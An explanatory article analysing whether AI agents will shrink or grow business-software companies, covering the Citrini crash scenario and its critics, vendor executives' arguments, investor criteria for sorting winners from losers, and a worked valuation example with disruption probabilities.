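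In the scenario, office workers hold half of US jobs and account for about three quarters of discretionary spending. As they lose their jobs or take worse ones, shops and restaurants sell less and turn to AI to cut costs. Agents that shop for consumers wipe out the profits of delivery apps and travel sites, and they avoid card fees by paying in other ways. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

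In the scenario, the damage then spreads to the financial system. Private equity firms had bought software companies with borrowed money, assuming that subscription revenue would continue. Some of these companies now default, including the support-software company Zendesk on a $5 billion loan. Life insurers hold a lot of this debt and have to sell assets or raise money in a falling market. Well-paid homeowners who have lost their jobs begin to miss mortgage payments. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak.

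Investors took the memo seriously enough to sell shares of companies it named. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, one participant listed losses of 6.6 percent for DoorDash, 5.8 percent for Mastercard and 7.2 percent for American Express on a day when the S&P 500 fell about 1 percent.

One detail of the scenario later came close to the truth when the real ServiceNow's stock fell 19 percent on October 29 over slower contract growth. This is limited support for the scenario, because contract growth can slow for many reasons other than layoffs at customers. The scenario also had threatened companies losing 40 to 60 percent of their market value by about then, but the real software index had reached its highest level in almost a year three weeks before ServiceNow's fall.

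### The critics and the economists' panel

Critics objected mainly to the step from lost jobs to economic collapse. When a company produces more with fewer workers, the money from its sales still goes to someone, whether to its owners as profit, its AI suppliers as revenue, or its customers as lower prices. For total spending to collapse while output booms, most of these recipients would have to leave the money unspent, and the government would have to let it happen. Barro wrote in *Good Things Are Good* that a crash caused by too much productivity growth makes little sense. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a similar rebuttal that blamed the panic on ignorance of basic macroeconomics, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). According to Daly's *The Convergence Problem*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson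 Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast.

Citrini's memo partly answers this by arguing that the gains go to the owners of computing power, and machines don't buy consumer goods. Lower interest rates can help banks and borrowers, but they don't make human work valuable again. On LessWrong, one participant asked why the Federal Reserve couldn't just create money and send it to households. Another replied that it could, but that even a 95 percent chance of the authorities getting it right would leave a 5 percent chance of disaster, which was the memo's subject. This reply is a fair defense of the memo as a warning, but it also implies that the crash depends on a serious policy failure as well as on AI.

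The software part of the scenario does not depend on such a failure. ServiceNow's customers could lay off workers and cancel their seats during an economic boom, and other companies could hire those workers. An investor can therefore reject the prediction of a crash and still expect software vendors to shrink.

In March 2026, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panel of finance experts whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would "substantially reduce current stock market valuations for firms with" many white-collar employees. The center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports the answers, weighted by each expert's confidence: 61 percent were uncertain, 10 percent agreed and 29 percent disagreed, including 8 percent who strongly disagreed.

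The panel's answer is weak evidence about software vendors in particular, because the question covered both them and the companies that buy their software. A bank may gain from a productivity boom because it can run with fewer office workers, while its software vendor loses those workers' seats. Combining the two kinds of company in one question may be one reason so many of the experts were uncertain.

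One panelist, Anil Kashyap, raised an objection that does apply directly to software. He said large organizations in the Citrini scenario respond "way, way more quickly than is plausible," and invited anyone who works in one to ask whether their employer could change that fast. Replacing a vendor or reorganizing a department can take years. A slow decline would still lower the value of a software company whose share price depends on cash flow in the 2030s and 2040s, but it would have time to change its products and prices.

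### Why good earnings do not refute the argument

Pessimists have two replies when someone points to a vendor's strong results. The simpler one is that long contracts delay the fall in revenue that follows a cut in seats. The other is that a vendor can lose bargaining power while keeping all its customers.

Suppose a customer pays $500,000 a year for a program, and building and maintaining a substitute would cost $900,000 a year, including an allowance for the risk that the project fails. The substitute is no threat at that price, and the vendor can probably raise its fee a little every year. If coding agents cut the cost of the substitute to $400,000 a year, the customer has no reason to pay the vendor much more than that, and the vendor will have to offer a discount of about 20 percent to keep the contract. Because the customer never builds anything, the vendor's lost revenue would not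 show up in a count of companies that have replaced their vendors.

Citrini's memo describes a fictional negotiation of this kind. A vendor's salesperson expects to raise the price by 5 percent, but the buyer mentions talks with OpenAI about replacing the product and gets a 30 percent discount. On a $500,000 contract, the vendor would receive $350,000 instead of the $525,000 it expected, a third less. Its costs would hardly change, so if its gross margin was 78 percent before the discount, its gross profit on the contract would drop from $390,000 to $240,000, or 38 percent. Because the example is invented, it illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence for it.

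AllMind's *Amid the ‘SaaSpocalypse,’ CIOs and CTOs take a harder line* reports that technology chiefs at companies including Bread Financial, Nice, Intuit and Docusign describe a move toward contracts of a year or less, and that buyers are considering agents of their own. Nice, Intuit and Docusign are software companies with plenty of engineers, so a threat to build is more believable from them than from most customers. The doubts that Kahn and Ives raise about building apply here too. If a vendor's sales staff are sure that a customer would never risk moving its payroll, they can ignore the threat and keep the price where it is.

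The pessimists' argument that long contracts are hiding losses also weakens over time. Most of the contracts that Salesforce's customers signed just before the February 2026 selloff expire between early 2027 and early 2029, and shorter contracts would reveal any damage sooner. Discounts and canceled seats should appear first in net revenue retention. If retention holds steady through these renewals, pessimists will no longer be able to make this argument.

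## The case that AI will raise demand for software companies

Many software executives expect agents to become their products' heaviest users. On an earnings call in August 2026, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff said people had told him that AI models would eliminate customer relationship management software. "Instead, they depend on it," he said. CRN's *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'* reported that agents' requests to Salesforce's applications had risen sixfold. People who share his view expect AI to help software companies in several ways, each depending on a different assumption.

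### Agents need records and rules

When a manager asks an agent to raise an employee's salary, the agent has to look up the current salary, check that the manager is allowed to change it, get a second approval if the raise is large, and enter the new figure where payroll will use it. An auditor may later want to know who approved the change and when. Workday's software already holds these records and enforces these rules. In Workday's *Fourth Quarter & Fiscal 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), its head of product, Gerrit Kazmaier, warns that companies that connect language models directly to their data risk creating "lawless agents."

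Josh Bersin's *The Reinvention of Workday* gives another example, the segregation of duties. A company may bar the employee who sets up a supplier's account from approving payments to that supplier. Bersin, an analyst who covers HR software, reports Workday's view that rebuilding such rules elsewhere would be expensive, slow and risky.

Executives also argue that language models are the wrong tool for calculations. A model is probabilistic, so it can give different answers to the same question, while a payroll program is deterministic and always gets the same result from the same figures. "You can't have probabilistic outcomes in running a payroll," says Aneel Bhusri, Workday's chief executive. Amit Zavery, a senior executive at ServiceNow, told Fortune (2026) that a company can't publish its financial report if it gets two different answers when it reconciles its accounts.

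This is a real difference between language models and ordinary programs, but it doesn't set software vendors apart from AI, because a coding agent can write an ordinary payroll program that gives the same result every time. AI already writes more than half of the code that Workday's engineers add to its products. Bhusri has a better argument in the knowledge needed to build the program, which has to follow tax and employment law in many countries and keep up with every change. The need for this knowledge protects payroll software well, but it gives little protection to products that hold few records and follow simple rules.

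AI companies buy this software too. Workday lists Anthropic among the customers that expanded their contracts in its fiscal fourth quarter, and Benioff says nine of the top ten AI companies more than quintupled their spending on Salesforce in a year. These companies should be better able than other customers to write a replacement. But they are also hiring quickly, so their spending is a poor guide to what a company with a shrinking staff will do.

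Even if agents need a vendor's records, the vendor gains only if it can charge agents for using them. A sixfold rise in requests means more traffic but not necessarily more revenue, and an inefficient agent may send ten requests where one would do. PitchBook describes start-ups such as Sierra and Decagon that put their own support agents in front of a customer's old system, which then does little more than store the data. NAND Research sees a similar risk for ServiceNow if Microsoft combines AI, security and data so well that customers no longer need a separate product to control their agents.

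Salesforce charges for its connection to Anthropic's Claude by including it in its more expensive editions, so a customer who prefers Claude to Salesforce's own agent still has a reason to upgrade. In December it announced a similar plugin for ChatGPT. According to Wheatley, a Salesforce executive told reporters that the permissions and controls customers have already set up carry over to these outside tools. This does not show how much of the customer's total spending then goes to the AI laboratory.

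### Vendors can write cheaper code too

By February 2026, more than three quarters of Workday's engineers used AI coding tools, and the number of code updates they delivered had grown 22 percent in six months. The count is a poor measure of useful work, since engineers can split one change into several updates. But Workday also says it built and released a new conversational product in only three months, so some of the gain in speed is probably real.

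The direct saving is fairly small. Salesforce spends about 14 percent of its revenue on research and development. If AI cut that by a fifth, Salesforce would save $1.2 billion, but a fall of about 3 percent in its average prices would cancel the saving.

Competition will probably force vendors to pass the saving on to customers, because every rival can use the same coding tools. PitchBook, which is otherwise optimistic about established vendors, accepts that AI erodes a vendor's protection if only the cost of writing code kept competitors out. Lower prices could still increase revenue if customers bought much more software, but if prices fell by a third, customers would have to buy 50% more just to keep revenue level. PitchBook expects demand for new business software to exceed supply for the next 20 years, which would make such an increase possible, but nobody can forecast demand that far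 ahead with much accuracy.

Workday is putting much of its gain from faster programming into new products, so shareholders will benefit only if those products sell. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and some other costs, was 29.6 percent in the year to January 2026, and it forecast about 30 percent for the following year. It told investors that margins would rise more slowly than planned because it was spending more on AI.

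### Existing customers are easier to sell to

A start-up with a good agent still has to find customers, pass their security reviews and persuade them to share their data, all of which an established vendor did years ago. Existing customers supplied roughly 60 percent of Workday's subscription growth in its last fiscal year. In the final quarter, about half of its deals with existing customers included AI products, and expansion deals that included AI were nearly 50 percent larger on average. This difference may exaggerate the effect of AI, because customers already planning a large purchase may be more likely to add an AI product.

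CRN reports that only 5 percent of the office workers who use Salesforce's sales and service products have moved to the higher editions, which cost 60 to 80 percent more. If another 20 percent of users upgraded, revenue from those products would rise by roughly 12 to 15 percent. Salesforce could then lose more than a tenth of its seats without revenue falling below its current level.

This calculation depends on customers buying the upgrade to get its agents while keeping most of their seats. PitchBook warns that many buyers expect AI to reduce the number of seats they need. A start-up has no seats to lose and can charge less. The new revenue is also still small compared with the old. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Agentforce passed $1.5 billion in annual recurring revenue in the summer, about 3 percent of Salesforce's total, and that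 the company left the figure out of its December results.

### Payment for finished work can come from wage budgets

Companies spend far more on wages than on software. The research firm Gartner expects worldwide software spending of $1.68 trillion in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *全球IT支出明年首破7万亿美元，AI基础设施和内存涨价是两大推手* (2026). In *Service as Software*, the venture capital firm Madrona puts spending on labor in the tens of trillions of dollars. A vendor that sells finished work, such as processed invoices, could receive some of the money its customers now spend on wages.

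PitchBook illustrates this with an employee who earns $75,000 a year and uses a program that costs $1,200. If the vendor sells an agent that does the same routine work for $10,000, the customer saves $66,200 and the vendor gets more than eight times as much revenue, enough to make up for eight lost seats.

The weak point is the $10,000 price. A customer might pay that much, but if several vendors offer equally good agents, competition will push the price toward the cost of supplying them. According to PitchBook's own note, professional work that used to cost $400 an hour is now available through a chat program for $20 a month. That is $240 a year, a fifth of what the vendor in the example earned from the seat.

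The ratio of software costs to wages also matters. In customer support, labor makes up 60 to 70 percent of costs and software 15 to 20 percent, according to figures collected by the investor Tom Tunguz. Taking the middle of each range, a department that spends $65 on wages spends $17.50 on software. If seats fall in proportion to jobs, vendors have to charge about 27 cents for every dollar of wages saved just to keep their revenue:

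**17.5 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.27**

In PitchBook's example, the same calculation gives less than 2 cents. The 27 cents covers all the software a support department uses, so a vendor that supplies only part of it would need less. Still, agents are much more favorable financially for vendors in jobs where software is now a minor expense.

Sequoia Capital's *Services* makes the wage-budget argument for start-ups. A company might pay $10,000 a year for the accounting program QuickBooks and $120,000 for an accountant to close its books. Sequoia expects the next great company to close the books for its customers. It advises founders to begin with work that companies already outsource, because the buyer has a budget for it, is used to paying for a result, and can replace an outside contractor more easily than reorganize a department.

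Sequoia thinks established AI tool companies will find this harder because they would often be taking over their own customers' work. An accounting firm may not want to buy software from a company that competes for its clients. Sequoia invests in start-ups and ends the article by inviting founders to get in touch, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the conflict with customers is real, and AI companies could get rich from wage budgets without helping the software vendors whose shares fell in February.

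### What the move to the cloud shows

Executives often compare AI with the move to the cloud, when online subscriptions replaced installed software. Before that, companies paid a large initial fee for a program they ran on their own computers, plus yearly maintenance. Bhusri told investors that Workday had reinvented personnel and finance software once with the cloud and could now do it again with AI. Workday's share price had halved over the previous year, Channel Dive reported.

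Adobe, an established vendor, grew after moving to subscriptions. In 2013 it stopped developing boxed versions of its design programs and offered new versions only by subscription. Revenue fell from $4.4 billion in fiscal 2012 to $4.1 billion in 2013, but reached $9.0 billion by 2018. TechRadar similarly argues that vendors who modernize for AI can benefit, but notes that smaller companies may struggle to rebuild their products as quickly as Salesforce did.

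The history is less comforting for Workday and Salesforce than their executives suggest, because both were newcomers when software moved online. Bhusri and Dave Duffield founded Workday in 2005 to sell online what older vendors sold as installed software. A start-up built around AI agents could cite the same history as evidence that it will take customers from Workday.

Adobe's move to cloud subscriptions also did not threaten its number of human users. A company with 1,000 designers needed 1,000 copies of Adobe's programs before the move and 1,000 subscriptions after it. AI may change how many people do the work as well as how customers pay, so a software vendor could copy Adobe's change of business model successfully and still shrink.

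### Who rejects the disruption thesis

Benioff has been the most outspoken critic of the idea that AI will destroy software companies. "This is not our first SaaSpocalypse," he said in February, comparing the selloff with the crisis of 2020, according to CRN's *Salesforce Q4 Earnings*. The comparison is weak, because the pandemic gave customers no cheaper substitute for Salesforce and made many of them rely more on online software. His later evidence is better. Salesforce reported that its sales, service and Slack products had more seats than a year earlier, according to CX Today's *Marc Benioff Maintains “There is No SaaSpocalypse”*, and that the share of business it was losing was near a record low.

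In December, Salesforce co-founder Benioff called seats "durable" and said customers were signing longer contracts. Longer contracts may mean that customers expect to need Salesforce for years, but they also delay the renewals at which any seat cuts would appear. Benioff owns a large stake in the company, so he gains if investors believe him.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke at a conference in San Francisco on February 3, the day software and data stocks fell most steeply. He called the idea that AI would replace software tools "the most illogical thing in the world," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Nvidia CEO Pushes Back Fear of AI Replacing Software Tools*. He argued that AI works with existing tools and doesn't need to reinvent them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia CEO* (2026). That is a good reply to the claim that agents make databases unnecessary,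 but it does little to answer the fear that customers will buy fewer seats, because one agent can use a program on behalf of many employees.

Huang's interest is less clear. Semafor reported that Nvidia helped ServiceNow build its AI platform, and Nvidia gains if software vendors buy more computing power. But it also sells chips for the AI models that customers might use to replace those vendors.

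Some investment strategists took a similar view in the autumn, after prices had recovered. Adam Turnquist of the brokerage LPL Financial said AI had been "more of an enabler" than a disruptor for many software companies, as quoted in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026). He also expected software shares to do better than chip shares. They did over the next seven weeks, but mostly because chip shares collapsed, so this is weak evidence that AI helps software companies.

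In late November, Marija Veitmane of State Street told the Financial Times that the idea of a world without software companies was oversimplified and clearly extreme. She pointed to strong profits and dependable sales, though pessimists also expect these to last until old contracts expire. Unlike Benioff, LPL and State Street don't depend on software sales, but both earn fees from clients who stay invested.

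Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management thinks the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centers may make AI coding a greater threat to established vendors, Sunil reports. PitchBook expected the infrastructure for agents to be ready for full-scale use at about the same time, but saw this as good for the vendors. More computing power would make it cheaper both for vendors to run agents and for customers to write their own software.

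Software executives also disagree about which companies AI will help. ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, says large companies need "deterministic outcomes" that they can audit, and he expects ServiceNow to provide them. According to *ServiceNow stock falls despite earnings beat* (Kahn, 2026), he also predicts that ServiceNow and language models will automate the work of "functional" software companies, a group that includes Salesforce and Workday. In August, Benioff said that Salesforce's new product for IT departments had 450 customers and was winning business from ServiceNow. Both men want their company to supply the main program through which agents work, and few customers will want to pay for two such programs.

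## The case for separating winners from losers

By late 2026, many investors expected AI agents to take business from some software companies and bring it to others. Lawrence Jamieson, co-head of equity markets for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at Barclays, told the Financial Times in November that investors had once seen the whole sector as under threat but were now trying to tell the lasting winners from the rest. Ben Preston, a strategist at the investment firm Orbis, said some vendors face real disruption, while others have private data, long customer relationships and specialist knowledge that AI can't easily copy.

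Software companies' share prices had already diverged by the summer. Pedone's *Software stocks have rarely seen such divergent performances* quotes a July note by Kirk Materne, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, saying that the market had "stopped pricing software as a single asset class." In Evercore's figures, shares of infrastructure software companies, which sell security, data and monitoring tools, had risen 51 percent in a year, while shares of application companies, whose programs office workers use directly, had fallen 40 percent. An investor with equal amounts in the two groups would have gained 5.5 percent, a figure that hides the split. Materne attributed the gap to terminal value, because investors now held very different views of how long each kind of company would last.

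Kristina Hooper, chief market strategist at the investment manager Man Group, told the Financial Times that investors don't yet know who AI's eventual winners and losers will be. She saw 2026 as a guessing game in which investors made hasty judgments, such as assuming that software would become obsolete. Such judgments are a reason to look at companies one by one and to distrust the share prices that result from them.

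### Six criteria

Analysts who sort software companies into winners and losers mostly look at the data the companies hold, how hard it is for customers to switch, who is responsible for errors, how much revenue comes from per-seat fees, how narrow the products are, and whether AI creates new demand for them.

Private data protects a vendor if competitors can't get it elsewhere and customers can't do without it. A start-up can quickly copy a credit-checking service's screens but not its decades of loan records. Investors doubted even this protection in February, when they sold shares of RELX and Thomson Reuters. Morningstar's *Software Stocks* argues, however, that switching costs are key to both companies' advantages, which suggests that a database is safest when customers have built it into their daily work.

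In February, JPMorgan named 19 software companies that it considered resilient to AI. *JPMorgan flags AI resilient software names after selloff* lists high switching costs and multi-year contracts among the bank's reasons. Contracts only postpone a customer's departure, but the cost of moving records, retraining staff and reconnecting other programs can prevent it. Agents may lower that cost, though, because converting records from one format to another is tedious work that a computer can check.

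Some buyers also want someone to hold responsible when a program makes a mistake. An employer whose payroll program withholds too little tax may face a penalty, and it has no vendor to sue if it built the program with its own coding agent. According to Oninvest's *Goldman offered stocks to protect against the "soft-apocalypse"*, Goldman Sachs used a version of this criterion in February for a basket of software shares, favoring businesses that AI can't easily replace because their work involves physical operations, regulation or human accountability.

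Software companies that charge per seat risk losing revenue when their customers employ fewer people. CrowdStrike, a security company, is less exposed because it charges mainly for each device it protects. Fewer employees would still mean fewer laptops to protect, but customers that run more agents will probably need more servers, which also need protection.

A vendor whose product does only one small job can lose a customer to a single good agent. Goldman bet against companies whose products automate office routines that customers might rebuild themselves. In BNN Bloomberg's *Ticker Take* (2026), the stock picker Boolani looked for companies with strength in several areas, "not just one-trick ponies," and chose CrowdStrike and its competitor Palo Alto Networks among five software shares.

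AI can also bring software vendors new business. Companies that let agents into their systems have to control what the agents can access and notice when one misbehaves. Materne calls the companies that sell such controls, along with data and monitoring tools, AI "scaffolding." In MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026), Jonathan Ho of the investment bank William Blair says investors went from seeing security as "threatened" by AI to seeing it as a "critical requirement for AI adoption." Another analyst traces the enthusiasm to Anthropic's release of its Mythos model, which made investors think harder about safeguards.

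### Five companies and their share prices

The criteria favor CrowdStrike and Microsoft, count mostly against Adobe, and are mixed for Salesforce and Intuit. The returns for Adobe, CrowdStrike and Intuit come from the Financial Times in late November. Lange (2026) reported in *Salesforce's Revenue Grew 13%, but Its Stock Is Down 30% This Year* that Salesforce's stock was down 30 percent for the year on December 4.

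| Company | In its favor | Against it | Share price in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike | New demand from AI, several security products, little reliance on seats | AI tools that find security flaws | +72% |
| Microsoft | Wide range of products, cloud revenue from AI, high switching costs | Office programs rely on seats | Recovered after an early fall |
| Salesforce | Customer records, high switching costs | Heavy reliance on seats, routines that agents can automate | −30% |
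| Adobe | Trained users, established file formats | Heavy reliance on seats, creative tasks that AI also performs | Down more than 30% |
| Intuit | Financial data, costly errors, little reliance on seats | Taxpayers can switch every year | −58% |

CrowdStrike's quarterly revenue rose 25.8 percent, and in August the company raised its full-year revenue forecast by about 1 percent, according to StockStory's *CrowdStrike (NASDAQ:CRWD) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales, Stock Jumps 11.7%* (2026). A 72 percent rise in the share price is far more than either figure explains, so most of it must come from a higher valuation multiple. Investors may expect AI to bring in many more security customers, or they may just have moved their money to fast-growing companies, since CrowdStrike was growing more than twice as fast as Salesforce. Palo Alto Networks' 89 percent gain adds little evidence because that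 company also sells security, and the same enthusiasm raised both stocks.

Microsoft's recovery is also hard to interpret. Barron's reports in *Microsoft, CrowdStrike, and 17 Software Stocks That Can Survive AI* that JPMorgan defended the company in February by pointing to faster growth at Azure, its cloud computing business. Azure rents out computing power, which AI uses in enormous amounts, so Azure's growth might lift Microsoft's shares even if customers were canceling Office seats.

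The worry about Adobe is that others will use AI to copy its software. Baystreet.ca's explanation of the November 17 selloff mentions ArtCraft, an AI-generated clone of Adobe software. A clone could attract casual users well before it persuaded a design studio to abandon years of files and training, so Adobe's exposure depends on how much it earns from each group.

The gap between these companies opened early in the year. CrowdStrike was already up 80 percent by July 6, and Salesforce and Adobe were each down between 34 and 35 percent. Sunil reported in October that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had at least doubled since January. CrowdStrike must then have lost at least 14 percent by late November:

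**1.72 ÷ 2.00 = 0.86**

Some of that fall came just after the US midterm elections. *Palantir Tumbles 10%, CrowdStrike Sinks 9%* (Moadel, 2026) reports that on November 5 the year's AI winners fell hardest, while the year's weakest shares barely moved. CrowdStrike's exposure to AI can't have changed much in one day. Popular shares have more owners with profits to take, and a company's return for the year partly reflects how popular its shares were on the day the return was measured.

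### Why Intuit fell despite its data

Intuit makes the argument from data as directly as any vendor. When Intuit published its May results, finance chief Sandeep Aujla called AI "a clear net tailwind" and said the company's models drew on "decades of actual filer and business data," according to Investing.com's *Intuit slumps to more than five-year low on slashed TurboTax outlook*. The shares fell more than 19 percent on May 21. Bloomberg's *Intuit Suffers Worst Plunge Since 2003 After Announcing Job Cuts* (2026) links the drop to slow sales of TurboTax, Intuit's tax program, and to the company's plan to cut about 17 percent of its staff.

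Analysts mostly blamed the tax season. Intuit had cited an industry-wide decline in the number of people filing returns, but Briefing.com's *Story Stocks* described the company's loss of some of its most price-sensitive customers as more worrying. KeyBanc also saw trouble in the do-it-yourself version of TurboTax. *INTU Hit By Wave Of Price Target Cuts* (Rautmare, 2026) reports that Barclays cut its price target, an estimate of what the shares will be worth, from $540 to $443 but still recommended them.

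The second setback came in August, when Intuit forecast revenue growth of 9 to 10 percent for its next fiscal year, down from 14 percent. StockStory's *Intuit (INTU) Stock Trades Down, Here Is Why* (2026) reports that the company expected TurboTax revenue to grow only 2 to 3 percent, after 7 percent the year before, and revenue from its email marketing service Mailchimp to stay flat or shrink slightly. JPMorgan cut its price target from $605 to $331 and saw a growing risk to the accounting program QuickBooks. In *Intuit Sinks 12% as AI Disruption Fears Spread From TurboTax to QuickBooks*, Moadel (2026) writes that investors treated the forecast as the first real evidence of disruption in a company's own numbers. The evidence is ambiguous, because a taxpayer who leaves for a cheaper program may have chosen an ordinary competitor rather than an AI agent.

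Intuit's fall suggests a flaw in the data criterion. The company can use decades of tax returns to improve its programs, but those records don't tie taxpayers to TurboTax. Customers who left probably wouldn't miss the data, because employers and banks would still send them the forms they need. A business with ten years of accounts in QuickBooks would lose more by leaving. A better criterion is therefore whether customers would miss the data, rather than how much of it the vendor owns.

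The price could also be wrong. Moadel's figures imply that Intuit's shares traded at about $280 when they were down 58 percent, well below even JPMorgan's reduced target. In May the company still expected earnings per share to grow by a percentage in the mid-teens each year. If they grow 15 percent while the price falls 58 percent, the multiple falls by about 63 percent:

**0.42 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.37**

That is a very large drop if Intuit's problems are limited to taxpayers who want the cheapest program. It is easier to justify if small businesses start using agents to do their own bookkeeping.

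### Salesforce, ServiceNow and conflicting criteria

Salesforce is harder to classify. Its customer records and the rules built around them tie customers to it, but it also relies heavily on per-seat revenue. None of the published lists shows how much protection from data is needed to offset a given share of per-seat revenue.

Without such weights, analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Goldman bet against Salesforce in February. In July, Materne grouped it with the year's losers but also named it one of his five favorite software shares for the second half. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) called the selloff a "misguided panic" and described Salesforce as one of the resilient winners it had hurt.

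Some of Salesforce's trouble may have little to do with AI. Jadeja (2026), in *Salesforce Beat Earnings but Is Down 10% and Nearly 28% This Year*, lists new debt alongside the cautious forecast and the company's bet on AI. Before the December results, Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told MarketWatch that even a quarter modestly better than expected should lift the shares. Salesforce beat the $11.5 billion in revenue that analysts had expected, but the shares fell.

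ServiceNow is a clearer failure for the criteria. It has large customers, long contracts and products that are difficult to remove, and JPMorgan put it on the resilient list with Microsoft and CrowdStrike. Its shares still fell 24 percent, from $122.90 on the morning of August 26 to $92.90 on November 17. A company that is hard for customers to leave can still have trouble finding new business, and part of the decline followed ServiceNow's October results, when, as Moadel reported at the time, slower contract growth worried investors.

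Investors also don't separate software companies as consistently as Materne suggests. Baystreet.ca attributes part of ServiceNow's November 17 fall to the selling of Salesforce shares. ServiceNow and Adobe each fell about 3 percent on the August morning after Intuit's forecast, although neither sells tax software. Investors may have learned something about agents in general from the forecast, but it is just as likely that many of them still sell software shares together when frightened.

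### Whether the criteria came before the prices

Critics can fairly ask whether analysts looked at which shares had risen and then thought of reasons. Goldman's basket, for example, combined bets on companies such as CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Oracle with bets against others, including Salesforce, Monday.com and Duolingo. According to Oninvest, it returned 62.66 percent in the twelve months to February 13, while the software index lost 12.3 percent. But Goldman presented the basket only in mid-February, when it already knew how every share in it had done. Anyone can put together a portfolio that did well over the past year, and a bank has a commercial reason to show one to clients.

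Still, Goldman did more than list stocks that had recently done well. Richardson notes in *Goldman Sachs names AI winners and losers as tech stocks tumble* that Microsoft had fallen 22 percent in six months when the bank chose it as a winner, and Oracle had lost nearly half its value since October. DocuSign was a safer choice as a loser, because the electronic signature company's shares had fallen 83 percent in five years, much of that before AI agents could do office work.

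Security is the best evidence that some investors stated the reasoning in advance. Goldman and JPMorgan both named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as winners in February, the same month investors sold security shares because Anthropic had released a tool for finding software flaws. The view that AI makes security more necessary became general only later, and most of the gains presumably came with it.

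The timing is less favorable for Salesforce. The sector was down about 25 percent for the year in early February. If Salesforce had fallen by the same amount, it lost only about another 7 percent between then and December 4:

**0.70 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.93**

Most of Salesforce's loss would then have come before Goldman called it a loser. But Goldman predicted only that the companies it bet against would lag the others in a recovery, and Salesforce did lag, since the sector had made up nearly all its losses by late November. The forecast was less accurate about the businesses themselves. Sunil attributes the autumn recovery partly to strong earnings at Salesforce and Accenture, a consulting firm that Goldman also bet against.

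Morningstar has a more systematic method. It rates companies by their "economic moat," meaning how well they can keep competitors away, and in 2026 it reassessed 132 companies that it thought AI might threaten. Morningstar's *27 US Stocks With Wide Moats* concludes that AI does not destroy every moat and names 27 companies whose moats should last. Because Morningstar applied one scale to many companies, it has less room to change its reasons from one stock to the next. Returns since it published the list would be a fairer test of its choices than returns since January. Revenue and renewals over several years would be fairer still, because investors can misjudge all 27 companies for a long time.

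## How investors turn these views into a valuation

To value a share, an investor who holds one of these views has to turn it into a forecast of the company's cash flow and discount that forecast, then compare the result with the market price. Acquisitions, debt and pay in shares complicate any real company's numbers, so this example uses an invented one. It had free cash flow of $3 billion last year, has no debt, pays its staff only in cash, and has shareholders who require a return of 10 percent a year.

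### One company, three forecasts

In the base case, AI makes no difference. Cash flow grows by 10 percent a year for ten years and by 3 percent a year after that. During the first ten years, growth and discounting cancel out, so each year adds $3 billion to today's value, for a total of $30 billion.

By year 11, cash flow has reached $8.015 billion. The value of a cash flow that grows steadily forever is next year's amount divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate:

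**8.015 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03) ≈ 114.5**

That is the value in billions of dollars at the end of year ten. Discounting it over ten years gives the terminal value in today's money, and adding the first ten years gives the value of the company:

**30 + 114.5 ÷ 1.10¹⁰ ≈ 30 + 44.1 = 74.1**

About 60 percent of the $74.1 billion comes from cash that arrives after year ten.

In the disruption case, nothing changes for three years because customers are still under contract. Then they renew for fewer seats at lower prices, and cash flow shrinks by 5 percent a year forever. The three good years are worth $9 billion. Cash flow in year four is $3.79 billion, and because it is now shrinking, the 5 percent is added to the discount rate:

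**9 + [3.79 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05)] ÷ 1.10³ ≈ 9 + 19.0 = 28.0**

The company is worth $28.0 billion, or 62 percent less than in the base case.

In the complementarity case, agents use the company's records heavily and the company finds a way to charge for it. Cash flow is again the same for the first three years, but then grows by 14 percent a year until year ten and by 3 percent a year afterwards. The same method gives a value of $90.0 billion.

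| | Disruption | Base | Complementarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash flow in year 3 | $3.99 billion | $3.99 billion | $3.99 billion |
| Cash flow in year 4 | $3.79 billion | $4.39 billion | $4.55 billion |
| Cash flow in year 10 | $2.79 billion | $7.78 billion | $9.99 billion |
| Value today | $28.0 billion | $74.1 billion | $90.0 billion |
| Difference from base | −62% | – | +21% |

An analyst who looked only at the first three years of results could not tell these companies apart, although one is worth more than three times as much as another.

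The disruption case removes nearly three times as much value as the complementarity case adds, but this ratio depends on the growth rates chosen. If the complementarity case assumed growth of 20 percent a year from year four to year ten, its gain would be as large as the disruption case's loss. Few companies with billions in cash flow grow that fast for so long, but an investor who expects agents to let software vendors capture money now spent on wages could defend that rate, and would then find many software shares cheap.

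### From a price to a probability

Investors rarely feel sure of one forecast. If they think disruption has probability p and otherwise expect the base case, the company is worth the weighted average:

**V = p × 28.0 + (1 − p) × 74.1**

Suppose they start out ignoring disruption and the share price then falls by 26 percent, about as much as IGV had lost for the year at its April price. The company is now worth $54.9 billion. Since certain disruption would cut the value by 62 percent, the price matches a probability of about 42 percent:

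**0.26 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.42**

Investors could have arrived at the April prices without believing that software companies were finished. For a company like this one, they only had to raise their estimate of the chance of disruption from zero to somewhat below 50%.

The 42 percent figure depends on how much disruption hurts cash flow and how likely investors thought it was before the price fell. If disruption only stops cash flow from growing after year three, the disrupted company is worth $39.0 billion, and the same price fall implies a probability of 55 percent. If disruption shrinks cash flow by 15 percent a year, the company is worth $19.2 billion and the probability is 35 percent. Investors who already gave disruption a 20 percent chance before the fall would have to raise it to 57 percent.

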